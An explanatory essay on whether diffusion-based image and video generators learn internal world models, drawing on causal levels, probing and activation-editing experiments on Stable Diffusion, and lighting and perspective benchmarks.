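# Do image and video generators learn counterfactual structure? What would count as evidence of a world model

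## The question, and what a world model would have to be

Image and video generators are neural networks that produce pictures or clips, usually from a written description. Current ones draw shadows on the correct side of an object, make distant things smaller, and show water splashing when a stone lands in it. No programmer gave them rules for perspective or light. They learned from very large collections of pictures, videos and captions, and researchers disagree about what they learned. Some think the network builds an internal representation of a scene, with objects, distances and light sources, and produces the picture from it. Others think it has learned which appearances go together, in enough detail to pass for knowledge of the scene. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passionate scientific debate" between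 people who see world models in these systems and people who see "sophisticated pixel predictors".

The companies that build the generators lean towards the first view. *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024), the report that introduced the video generator Sora, called scaling up such models a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) credited Google DeepMind's generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics". Google's chief executive went further in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), telling developers that with world models, AI is moving from predicting text to "simulating reality". He was introducing a product that generates video, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* says it reasons about what should happen next. These announcements rest mostly on hand-picked clips. The sceptics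 include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company with a rival approach. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University, includes video generation systems in a list of things that world models should not be.

A clip of a ball with a correct shadow does little to decide between the two accounts, since both predict it. They make different predictions when something in the scene changes. We therefore need to know whether the network would have drawn a longer shadow if the lamp had hung lower, and whether it would have done so because of the lamp.

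### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix a real picture x with random noise ε and give the network the result, x_t = a_t·x + b_t·ε. The index t sets the proportions, from an almost intact picture at low t to almost pure noise at high t. The network also receives t and, usually, a caption c. It produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and training adjusts its weights, often billions of them, to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖² over the training set.

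Generation runs in the other direction, starting with pure noise. A program passes the noise to the network together with a caption, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats the process on the result. After some tens of rounds, what remains is a new picture. The broad layout settles in the early rounds and the fine texture in the late ones. Flow-matching models belong to the same family, but they learn the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself.

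Pictures are large, so most of these systems work on a compressed version instead of pixels. A separate network, called an autoencoder, first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the VAE latent, and expands the finished latent into a picture at the end. In the original Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, this compression turns 786,432 numbers into 16,384. For video, the latent covers a block of frames, and many models generate all the frames together, unlike a simulator, which computes each moment from the one before.

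The training error has no term for depth, lamps or weight, and it never compares a scene with an altered version of the same scene. A model can therefore learn how scenes work only as a by-product of learning to estimate noise well. There is a reasonable argument that it should, because a network of limited size can fit billions of photographs more efficiently with a few reusable regularities about geometry and light than with a separate rule for every arrangement of objects. But this is not guaranteed. Many local rules of thumb, such as placing a dark patch beneath a round object on the side away from a bright patch, might lower the error just as well, and training does not select a general law over a rule of thumb when both produce the same noise estimates.

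### Probes, axes and edits

To find out which of these a network contains, researchers look at its activations, the numbers its inner layers compute as it processes an input. A layer may have thousands of activations for each small patch of an image, and individual activations may not be interpretable on their own.

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the scene from a network's activations. To probe for the angle of a lamp, for example, a researcher runs many pictures with known lamp angles through the network, records the activations z at one layer, and fits a formula, often just a weighted sum w·z + b, that returns the angle. The formula's accuracy on pictures not used in the fitting is the property's decodability. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in an accessible form. It does not show that later layers use it, because a layer with thousands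 of activations allows a great many weighted sums, and some may track the lamp angle only because other features of the pictures vary with it.

Researchers can also change the activations. An axis, or direction, is a line in activation space (or in the latent) along which one attribute of the output changes. For example, adding a multiple of some vector v to z and running the remaining layers can make the shadows grow or the face age. If the other attributes stay roughly the same, the axis is separable. An edit is a change of this kind to the network's numbers, whereas an intervention sets one variable of the depicted world to a chosen value, such as the lamp's angle to 30 degrees, and lets the effects follow. Experiments are needed to test whether an edit has the same result as the intervention it is supposed to stand for. Editability means that the results match.

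### One shadow, three questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The example of a shadow is enough to show how they differ.

A ball 10 cm high stands on a table. Light from a lamp reaches it at an angle θ to the tabletop, and its shadow has length s = h/tan(θ) + u, where h is the ball's height and u covers all other influences on the length, such as a slight tilt of the table. Over many scenes, u averages zero and is independent of the height and the lamp. A structural causal model is built from equations like this one, which give a variable as a function of its causes and an unobserved noise term.

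In this scene, the lamp is at 45 degrees and the shadow is 12 cm long. Since tan(45°) is 1, the height and angle account for 10 cm of that, so u = 2.

In this example, the balls in the picture collection average 10 cm overall, but photographers mostly used the low lamp, at 30 degrees, for small balls, which averaged 6 cm. Three questions about a lamp at 30 degrees therefore have three different answers.

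| Level | Question | Shadow length |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How long is the shadow, on average, in pictures where the lamp is at 30 degrees? | 6/tan(30°) = 10.4 cm |
| Intervention | How long would it be, on average, if someone set the lamp to 30 degrees in every scene? | 10/tan(30°) = 17.3 cm |
| Counterfactual | How long would it have been in this scene, had the lamp stood at 30 degrees? | 10/tan(30°) + 2 = 19.3 cm |

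Pearl writes the association as E[s | θ = 30°] and the intervention as E[s | do(θ = 30°)]. The "do" means that someone sets the lamp's angle regardless of the ball's size, so low lamps no longer tend to go with small balls. A generator that faithfully reproduces the collection should respond to a prompt for a low lamp by drawing small balls with shadows of about 10.4 cm. That length matches the low-lamp pictures in the collection, but it is the wrong prediction for the average shadow if someone lowered the lamp.

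Calculating the counterfactual takes three steps. First, we use the observed shadow to find the hidden term, u = 2. Then we set the lamp to 30 degrees, leaving the ball and the table unchanged. Finally, we use the equation to calculate the new length. The extra 2 cm are specific to this table on this occasion, so averaging over scenes loses them. They are also the hardest part to learn from data, because it has been mathematically proven that two models can fit every observation and every experiment equally well and still give different answers about an individual case.

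### Stretching a shadow and moving a lamp

Suppose someone finds an axis in a generator along which shadows lengthen, and moves along it until the ball's 12 cm shadow is 19.3 cm long, exactly the length the counterfactual requires. The ball's size and colour and the background don't change, so the axis is separable.

The rest of the picture may still be wrong. With a lower lamp, the bright spot on the ball would sit lower, a cup beside the ball would also cast a longer shadow, and a lamp visible in the frame would hang nearer the table. An axis that merely stretches the ball's shadow changes none of these. It also gives the wrong shadow for a ball of a different size. A ball twice as tall, at 20 cm, has a 22 cm shadow with the lamp at 45 degrees. Lowering the lamp to 30 degrees should lengthen the shadow to 36.6 cm, but an axis that adds the same 7.3 cm as before gives only 29.3 cm. Removing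 the ball should remove its shadow too. If a longer dark patch remains on the empty table, the network was storing the shadow as a shape rather than as an effect of the ball and the lamp.

A model can also make the opposite error, changing a cause when only its effect was edited. Painting a longer shadow onto a real table does not lower the lamp. But in a network that had learned only which things occur together, lengthening the shadow might also lower the lamp, because long shadows and low lamps tend to appear in the same picture. In a model with causal structure, moving the lamp changes the shadow, but not the other way round.

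So separability can be the wrong thing to look for. It suits an attribute whose change should affect nothing else, such as the colour of a wall in dim light. It would be a bad sign for a lamp, because moving a lamp should also change the shadows. The test should be whether changing an attribute also changes the things that depend on it and nothing else.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researcher may have picked a poor direction, or changed one layer while later layers restored the original value from elsewhere.

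### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for a world model inside a network that an experiment can check. The three Harvard researchers were tired of arguments in which, as they put it, nobody could tell what people were arguing about.

They begin with a world W, here the actual room with the ball and the lamp. An observation function α, here the camera, maps the world to data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. An inner layer with activations Z divides f into two functions, f₁ from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁.

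A world model is then a space M of simplified states, together with two functions that reach it by different roads. One, φ₁, goes there from the world directly: someone walks into the room with a protractor and measures the lamp's angle. The other, g, goes there from the activations, and is in effect a probe. The requirement is

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

If we photograph the room, run the photograph through the first half of the network, and apply the probe, we should get the angle measured with the protractor. A good approximation is enough, since hardly any network computes anything exactly.

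Both functions have to be simple. Experimenters choose a class for g in advance, such as linear functions, and φ₁ has to be something a person can understand. Without this limit the definition would be empty, because one could pick any function of the activations and call its values the model. Some cases still meet the definition too easily, so Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude them.

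The model must be *learned*. This condition fails if an equally simple function could read M directly from the input, because the network has then only preserved information that was already accessible. Word counts alone, for example, contain a rough linear map of many facts about the world, without any neural network. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, if a system's state has n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number are enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A video network receives many successive frames, so finding a moving object's state in its activations is weak evidence of a learned model until someone has tried the same probe on the frames themselves. A related control replaces the first half of the network with a random function and checks whether the probe still succeeds.

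It must be *emergent*, which Li and colleagues use narrowly to mean that no simple function can recover M from the output. If the task is to report the lamp's angle, finding that angle one layer before the output doesn't meet this condition.

The world model must also be *causal*, meaning that the second half of the network uses it. The activations could consist of two blocks, with a perfect map of the room in one while the output depends only on the other. A probe would correctly find the map, even though the map had no effect on the output. Researchers can test for this by editing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues illustrate the test with a 2017 text network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the writer was pleased. When the experimenters held that unit at zero, the network wrote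 negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive reviews. Formally, a function φ₂ of the model must determine some aspect A of the output, here its tone: h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where h reads the tone from the text. If M determines the entire output, the model is causally complete. The review unit was not, because it did not determine the next character, and Li and colleagues expect to find causally complete models only in toy problems.

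The definition concerns what is inside a network, not how well it performs. A lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also allow that a network can contain a world model and still rely on crude shortcuts, as happens in networks that play the board game Othello. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most *local* models, which hold for some kinds of input and fail for others.

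Diffusion models fit this scheme with one adjustment. When a model generates an image from pure noise, there is no real room or camera to measure, so experimenters have to estimate the depth or the lamp's angle from the finished image. They then test whether the model's activations contained those values while the image was still forming.

A network could meet every condition in the definition without containing anything that corresponds to a lamp. For the shadow-stretching axis, M could be just the length of the shadow. A linear probe reads that length from the activations, but no linear function of the input or output pixels does if shadows vary in position and brightness. Moving along the axis changes the shadow in the output. The network therefore has a world model of shadow length under this definition. Li and colleagues call their criteria relatively weak, say that they wanted a minimal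 definition, and deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. Their definition covers whether a state is represented, but to show that a network models the lamp, one also needs to know what follows when the state changes.

### Definitions that ask for more

Most other definitions start from that second part. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, the term "world model" has long had a narrow meaning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a learned transition function T̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) together with a reward predictor. The function takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. The action plays the same role as "do" in Pearl's notation.

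LeCun's version is close to this. His slides define a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a similar description from his talk, in which the system predicts the state that will result from the current state of the world and an imagined action. LeCun also requires the prediction to be made in an abstract representation that leaves out the details. He explains why in *AI for the Real World*, in an interview by Gamble, an investor in his company. If you let go of a pen balanced upright on your hand, you know that it will fall, but you can't know in which direction, or what every pixel of the next frame will be. He argues that training a system to predict all of that ruins it because the task is impossible.

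These two demands should be treated separately, because any system might pass or fail the test about interventions, while the demand for abstraction rules out every image and video generator by its architecture, however well it answers questions about lamps. The pen example is also a weaker objection to diffusion models than to older systems, which averaged all the possible falls into a blur. A diffusion model starts from random noise and can generate one definite fall, and LeCun's own slides list such models among the methods that handle uncertainty by sampling. The remaining objection is that a network that uses capacity on texture has less left for structure. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, does not fully accept even that. It grants that exact pixel reconstruction should not be the final goal, but treats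 reconstruction quality as a useful sign of what a compressed representation has lost, and leaves the dispute to testing.

The same article defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from one state to another, built with finite computing power. It puts understanding before prediction, and argues that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures but still be an unreliable simulator if it fails to preserve hidden state, causal structure or the meaning of an intervention. A position paper, *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds*, argues that a world model must be able to simulate what-if scenarios, the third of Pearl's levels.

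Other authors define a world model by what it is used for or by what components it has. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, requires a model to predict how the future changes under a robot's actions, in a form that helps the robot decide; generating plausible future video is not enough. Yet most of the models it discusses are video generators with actions as an added input. In *OpenWorldLib*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) require perception, simulation that responds to actions, and long-term memory. They count interactive video generation as central to the field but exclude text-to-video generation, because a text-to-video system receives no rich perceptual input from an environment. They concede in the same passage that generating videos shows some understanding of physics. Their criterion concerns a system's inputs, so it doesn't settle whether a network that receives only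 text has learned how shadows work. The authors include members of the Kling team at Kuaishou, which makes a leading video generator, so hostility to video generators is unlikely to explain the exclusion.

On the other side, Parker-Holder and Fruchter also include actions in their definition, describing world models as systems that let agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their own actions will affect it. Genie 3, the system they announced, generates an environment frame by frame while a user steers through it, keeps it largely consistent for several minutes, and accepts typed commands that change the weather or add a character. They present these commands as a source of counterfactual scenarios. In form, this meets LeCun's demand about interventions, and it is a real advance over a generator that turns one prompt into one clip. But letting users pose counterfactual questions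 does not show that the resulting scenes are correct. For example, a system might respond to a command for rain by wetting the street but leaving the puddles without reflections.

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the camps, treating video generators as candidate world models with a specific deficiency. A classical world model keeps a compact state S_t and updates it by a rule, S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t), where A_t is the action. Large video generators have no separate state variable. Their "state" is everything observed so far, S_t ≡ O_{1:t}, and whatever they compute about the scene is spread across the network's activations. This describes how engineers built the systems. The network could still have learned to represent a state on its own, but nobody can read that state directly from a variable in the program.

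Memory and control matter a great deal to someone building a robot, but they have very little to do with whether a network connects the lamp with the shadow. Two senses of "world model" are enough for that question. In the weak sense, which Li and colleagues define, the network has learned an internal representation of the scene's state and uses it to produce the output. In the strong sense, the network also has rules that give the right consequences when that state changes, so that the shadow grows by the right amount when the lamp is lowered and disappears when the ball is removed. A text-to-video generator could in principle satisfy either definition, and an interactive generator could fail both.

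Prompts are a poor way to test whether a generator has a world model. Wang and colleagues point out that if a caption mentions a falling apple and an apple falls, it is unclear whether the network followed the physics of the scene or the caption. One remedy is to look for something the caption leaves open. The caption "a ball on a table" doesn't specify how far each part of the picture is from the viewer, so if those distances appear in the activations while the picture is forming, the network must have supplied them.

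## Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for such distances in Stable Diffusion. Viégas and Wattenberg later worked with Li on the definition of a world model. They chose version 1 because it was open, millions of people used it, and its developers had trained it without any depth measurements. A later version accepts a depth map as an extra input, which would have spoiled the test.

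### The pictures and the probes

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each, using a new caption and new starting noise for every picture. The generated scenes have no true depth to measure, so the team took its labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimates how near each pixel is relative to the rest of the picture. TRACER outlines the most conspicuous object, and everything else counts as background. The team then removed sexual and violent pictures, visibly corrupted ones (about a tenth), images with almost no depth, such as black-and-white comics, and any in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 pictures, 246 for fitting the probes and 371 for testing them.

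They probed the network's 16 self-attention layers, in which each patch of the picture can draw on the activations of every other patch. Judging depth seems to require information from across the picture, since convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring patches, gave weaker results. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and denoising step. Each probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one patch, which number between 320 and 1,280 depending on the layer. It uses the same weights at every patch, so it can't learn that objects tend to stand in the middle of a picture unless the activations encode position.

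The foreground probe's score is the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B|/(|A|+|B|), where A is the region the probe marks as foreground and B is the region TRACER marks. It is 0 if the regions don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. The depth probe's score is its root mean squared error against MiDaS. MiDaS estimates depth on a relative scale, not in metres, so these errors are meaningful only when compared with each other.

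| Source of the activations | Foreground overlap (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Most of the signal is present by step 5, when a person sees mostly noise in the unfinished picture. In one example, the probe traced the foreground object at step 2. TRACER found nothing in such early pictures, and in another example MiDaS failed until step 11.

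Later work on Stable Diffusion 1.4 found traces of the layout even earlier. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns out of thousands. They matched these patterns to objects and predicted where each object named in the caption would appear. During the first step, before the network had removed any noise, the overlap between the predicted and final regions averaged 26% of their combined area. This is a rough prediction, but the network's only input was a caption and random numbers.

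### Luck, the latent and the labels

Chen and colleagues fitted the same probes to a copy of the network with random weights to rule out probes that succeed by luck. The random copy did far worse, even though the table favours it by comparing its best layer with the trained network's average over layers.

Alternatively, the VAE latent, the compressed picture the network works on, might already contain depth in an accessible form. To check this, Chen and colleagues passed the partly denoised latents to the VAE and probed its self-attention layer. The probe found almost nothing at step 5, and at step 15 it found the foreground fairly well but did poorly on depth.

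These controls bear on Li and colleagues' condition that a world model must be learned. The case that depth meets this condition is good, but the case for the foreground of a finished picture is weaker, because the VAE makes much of the outline available without the diffusion network. The gap at step 5 is very wide, but the VAE, TRACER and MiDaS all learned from clean pictures and may perform poorly on noisy ones. Fitting the linear probe to the noisy latent itself would be a more direct control. Chen and colleagues do not report one, though the probe would probably fail because the latent has only four numbers at each position.

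The labels are a more serious weakness, because a probe trained to match MiDaS also learns its mistakes. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, avoided this by using real photographs with recorded depths, shadows and object outlines. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through Stable Diffusion and averaged the activations over each of two regions. A linear classifier then predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question about the pair, such as whether one region is farther away than the other, or whether a shadow belongs to a given object. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50%. Stable Diffusion's activations scored 99.6% for depth, 95.4% for shadows and 84.8% for occlusion, which meant recognising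 that two visible pieces belong to the same partly hidden object.

Depth in Stable Diffusion is therefore not an artefact of MiDaS. The shadow score is harder to interpret, because an object's own shadow is usually the nearest one, so position alone might give the answer. DINOv2, which analyses images but cannot generate them, did as well as Stable Diffusion on both questions (99.7% and 95.8%). High decodability seems common in networks trained on very many images, whether or not they can generate images.

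### Moving an object from the inside

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses its depth and foreground representations, Chen and colleagues edited them. They took the outline of the foreground object in a finished picture and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. Then they started the generation again with the same caption and the same noise. At each chosen layer they paused the network and calculated a loss L, the mismatch between the probe's reading of the activations z and the shifted outline. The probe's weights stayed fixed while an optimiser repeatedly changed the activations in the direction that reduced the mismatch, in essence

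z ← z − η · ∂L/∂z,

where η is the size of each change. Once the probe reported the object in its new place, the altered activations went on to the next layer and generation resumed.

For the foreground, the team edited the self-attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps. They made no edits in the remaining steps.

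Five shifts for each test picture gave 1,855 edited pictures. TRACER outlined the foreground object in each, and the median Dice between TRACER's outline and the shifted outline was 0.69. The original pictures scored 0.46 against the same shifted outlines, because a large object that moves by a hundred pixels still overlaps its old position. A score of 1 was not a realistic target, since the outlines from the probes that guided the edits had a Dice of only about 0.85 with TRACER's. In the depth experiment, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

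The caption and the starting noise were the same in both runs, so the edit must have moved the object. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation. Tinaz and colleagues got a similar result by strengthening the patterns for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture, which made the object appear there. This method worked only early in the process. In one edit halfway through, they tried to move a large book into the top left corner, but the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner became another book.

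By Li and colleagues' definition, Stable Diffusion therefore has a world model in the weak sense, at least of where the main object is and roughly how far away things are. The experiment does not test the strong sense. When a motorbike moves to the right, its shadow should move too, a shiny floor should reflect it in a new place, and whatever stood behind it should come into view. Chen and colleagues did not check for these changes or measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The depth edit is an even weaker test, because it slides the entire depth map and fills the empty strip with copies of the edge values. A picture that had only shifted sideways in its frame, with every object at its old distance, would pass.

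A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. The researchers copied an object's depth values to another part of the map and gradually pushed the copy back. A second object appeared there and receded as they did so. In some pictures the distant copy also went out of focus, as it might in a photograph, although the depth map does not specify focus. In one it became smaller, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had already shrunk the copy in the depth map to match perspective. They had to prepare each map by hand, so they showed a few examples and took no measurements.

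### Lines that do not meet

MiDaS produces a depth map for any picture, even one of an impossible room, so agreement with its depth maps can't establish that a scene's geometry is consistent. Testing that requires checking the finished pictures against the rules of projection. In a photograph, parallel edges such as the two sides of a corridor converge on a single vanishing point, and all shadows from one lamp must be compatible with a single lamp position.

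Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that generated pictures often break these rules. They cite Chen and colleagues among the researchers who think generators have some grasp of geometry, but argue that the models fail to turn it into accurate pictures. They trained three classifiers to tell real photographs from generated ones using geometric features instead of pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the picture, and the third only a "perspective field", an estimate of how each point is oriented towards the horizon. Generated pictures often contain telltale textures that might affect these features, so the team first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and then focused mainly on pictures that it could not classify or got wrong.

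The geometric classifiers reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.97. On indoor images where the pixel classifier performed near chance, with an AUC of 0.51, a classifier that used only straight lines reached 0.82. Kandinsky 3 was the only generator in the training data, but the classifiers also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, though not on DeepFloyd.

A classifier like this detects differences, which may not be errors. Generated rooms might contain fewer lines or show more walls head-on without breaking any law of perspective. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of their geometric features were enough to beat chance. But the classifiers did better than those statistics, and maps of the image regions that influenced the classifiers showed real errors in the examples, such as two chairs with shadows from different lamps.

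All of this is consistent with the probing results. Some of the best probes of Stable Diffusion read depth on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A network could get the distance of every patch about right and still draw a shelf whose edges miss the vanishing point by a wide margin. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that accurate perspective requires details to be coordinated very tightly across the whole picture. They expected that generators would need a new design, and that more training data would not be enough.

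### Newer generators

The subtitle of their paper ends with "for now", and the generators they tested are old. Evidence about perspective in newer generators is limited. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes how the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid still uses vanishing points and shadows to expose fakes. *ControlVP* (2025), which introduces a tool for correcting vanishing points, says that even state-of-the-art models get them wrong, but its examples come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, which were no longer new in 2025.

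*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) tested lighting more thoroughly, using photographs of about a thousand rooms, each lit from many directions by a movable flash. Every photograph originally included two small spheres. The researchers covered these with flat grey discs and asked 16 generators from the past four years to draw two matte grey spheres in their place. The shading on a sphere reveals the direction of the light, which the generator could only have inferred from the rest of the room. The median error was 11.4 degrees for the best model, FLUX.1 Fill, and 34.8 degrees for the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The measurement method was itself off by about 9 degrees on the real spheres, so the best generators may be nearly as accurate as the test can detect.

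Accuracy did not improve over the four years, however, and larger models had no advantage. FLUX.1 Fill, from November 2024, beat its own successors. When the flash moved to the side, the light on the drawn spheres shifted the same way, but in most models it did not shift far enough. When the light came from above and behind, the typical error was 42 degrees. Giroux and colleagues suspect that developers train for pictures that please people, who rarely notice a lighting error below 30 or 40 degrees.

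The second sphere was there to test whether a generator estimates the lighting of the whole room or just matches nearby colours. Light from a flash reaches two places at slightly different angles, and for 12 of the 16 models the median error in that difference was 5 degrees or less. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this figure, so it rules out a large consistent bias but not large errors in individual pictures.

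In all these tests the generator sees the room as it is. Other benchmarks ask it to change something, which provides the check missing from the 2023 experiment, though they use written instructions instead of edits to activations. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) contains 900 such instructions. If the instruction is to remove an object, its shadow and reflection should go as well. The language model GPT-5 then answers yes-or-no questions about marked regions of the edited image, and the score is the percentage of answers that are right. On shadows and other effects of how light travels, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 63% and Nano Banana Pro 61%; on reflections they scored 68% and 70%. Describing the expected result in the instruction raised the overall score of Qwen-Image-Edit from 58% to 68%, and that of a weaker model, Bagel, from 45% to 66%. Some of the failures therefore come from not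 working out the consequences of a change, since the same models can draw those consequences when the instruction describes them.

Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, doubt that language models can judge such details. When they asked GPT-5.5 to pick the more realistic of two pictures, it chose the real photograph over the one by Flux 2 Max in only 28% of trials. GPT-Image-1.5 leads most categories of PICABench but came last of six in their own test, which compares generated images directly with real photographs. For this test, they took about a thousand pairs of indoor photographs with a bare bulb on a stand, changing only whether the bulb was on or off, and told each generator to switch the bulb on or off. The second photograph shows how the same room looked with only the lamp changed, which is very nearly a counterfactual in the sense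 of Pearl's third level.

A generator may choose a brighter bulb or a different exposure than the photographers did, and the comparison has to allow for this. Küchler and colleagues divide the "on" picture by the "off" picture, pixel by pixel, to isolate the effect of the lamp. They call this ratio E_R for the photographs and E_G for the generator. If the generator has the light right, then in each colour channel

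E_G = C · E_R + K − C,

where C is the relative strength of its bulb and K its change of exposure, both constant across the picture. The score removes C and K by subtracting the median from each ratio image and dividing by the typical deviation from that median. It then takes the average difference between the two.

Nano Banana Pro did best, with an error of 0.81 for switching the lamp on, against 2.34 for GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers call the leading models remarkably consistent with real physics. In one picture, Nano Banana 2 gave a flying dove a new shadow on the wall. But an error of 0.81 means the average mistake is almost as large as the typical variation in the lamp's effect across the room, although a few badly wrong regions may account for much of that error. The scores also exclude the worst fifth of each model's pictures. Errors were larger where little of the lamp's light reached,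 and Flux 2 Max, when instructed to switch the lamp off, kept a staircase's shadows that only the lamp had cast.

These benchmarks test only the finished pictures, so they can't show whether a generator derives the new shadows from an internal representation of the room. The strongest performers are commercial systems whose activations outsiders can't inspect, but Qwen-Image-Edit, which came third in the lamp test, has public weights. Researchers could try to switch on the lamp by editing the model's activations, as Chen and colleagues did to move objects, and then compare the resulting shadows with those in the photographs.

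## Directions that change one attribute of an image

Chen and colleagues moved objects in Stable Diffusion by computing new activations for each picture separately. A direction is simpler to use, because one vector, found in advance, can make many different faces smile, and another can make them look older. Engineers have built useful tools on such directions. The directions also look like evidence that the network represents age separately from everything else in a face.

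### Finding an axis

The method goes back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z) in a single pass. Moving a distance α along an axis v gives

x(α) = G(z + αv).

At α = 0 this is the original picture. Larger values push the attribute further, and negative values reverse it.

In 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala found such an axis by arithmetic. They averaged the z of a few pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces. The generator produced a smiling man, so the difference between the first two averages works as an axis for smiling. Later researchers fitted a linear classifier to many labelled pictures and used the direction in which its score rose fastest. Without using labels, Härkönen and colleagues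 (2020) computed the directions along which a GAN's activations varied most, then looked at how each one changed the picture.

In a diffusion model, the closest equivalent of z is the starting noise, but adding a vector to it rarely changes only one attribute. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) therefore added the vector to the network's activations during the early denoising steps. Their models used a U-shaped network, which shrinks the picture to a small grid and expands it again, and they added the vector where the grid is smallest. The same vector had much the same effect on different pictures.

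Concept sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, change the network's weights W instead. Training produces a small adjustment ΔW, and the user chooses its strength α in W + αΔW. A person training an age slider can also list attributes to preserve, such as race. The slider is then trained to separate age from those attributes, so their separation reveals less about how the generator was organised beforehand.

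Gandikota and a team at Adobe Research tried to make sliders for the things a person drawing a dog would think of, such as its ears and tail, but the pictures varied in other ways, for example from golden retriever to pit bull (Adobe Research, 2025). The team then built a system that finds the main ways a model's pictures of a subject vary and makes a slider for each.

### What else changes

To measure separability, researchers run attribute classifiers on the picture before and after the move. If a_j is the score for attribute j, the change is

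Δ_j(α) = a_j(G(z + αv)) − a_j(G(z)).

A separable age axis has a large Δ for age and values near zero for gender, glasses, hair colour and other attributes. However, the measurement depends on the accuracy of the classifiers. A classifier that partly relies on grey hair to judge age will score a face as older when only the hair has changed.

Directions based on labelled photographs often change more than one attribute. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair tends to go with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Moving a picture straight across a classifier's boundary for blond hair can change all three. The paper's method splits a picture's representation into a set of directions and moves along one at a time. The name of a direction can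 still be misleading. An automatic labeller called one direction "tracks", but it represented only a central view down a receding railway track, not rails elsewhere in a picture.

Bender and colleagues call the resulting pictures counterfactuals, a common term in research on explaining classifiers for similar pictures that the classifier would label differently. Such a picture need not show what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances, which is what "counterfactual" means at Pearl's third level.

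### Age and grey hair

A small calculation shows how attributes get mixed. Suppose a generator has a direction u_age for wrinkles and other facial signs of age, and a direction u_grey for grey hair. The two are at right angles and have length one. Half the faces in a collection are old and half are young; 60% of the old ones have grey hair, and so do 5% of the young ones. Someone who doesn't know the two directions looks for an age axis by subtracting the average z of the young faces from that of the old ones. If the groups differ in nothing else, the result is

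v_age = u_age + 0.55 u_grey.

The same method applied to grey and other hair gives v_grey = u_grey + 0.63 u_age.

An edit that ages a face and also greys the hair looks right, because people do go grey as they age, but an edit that greys the hair and also adds wrinkles is wrong, because dyeing someone's hair grey does not give them wrinkles. The calculation of these directions uses only how often the attributes occur together, so it does not separate the two cases.

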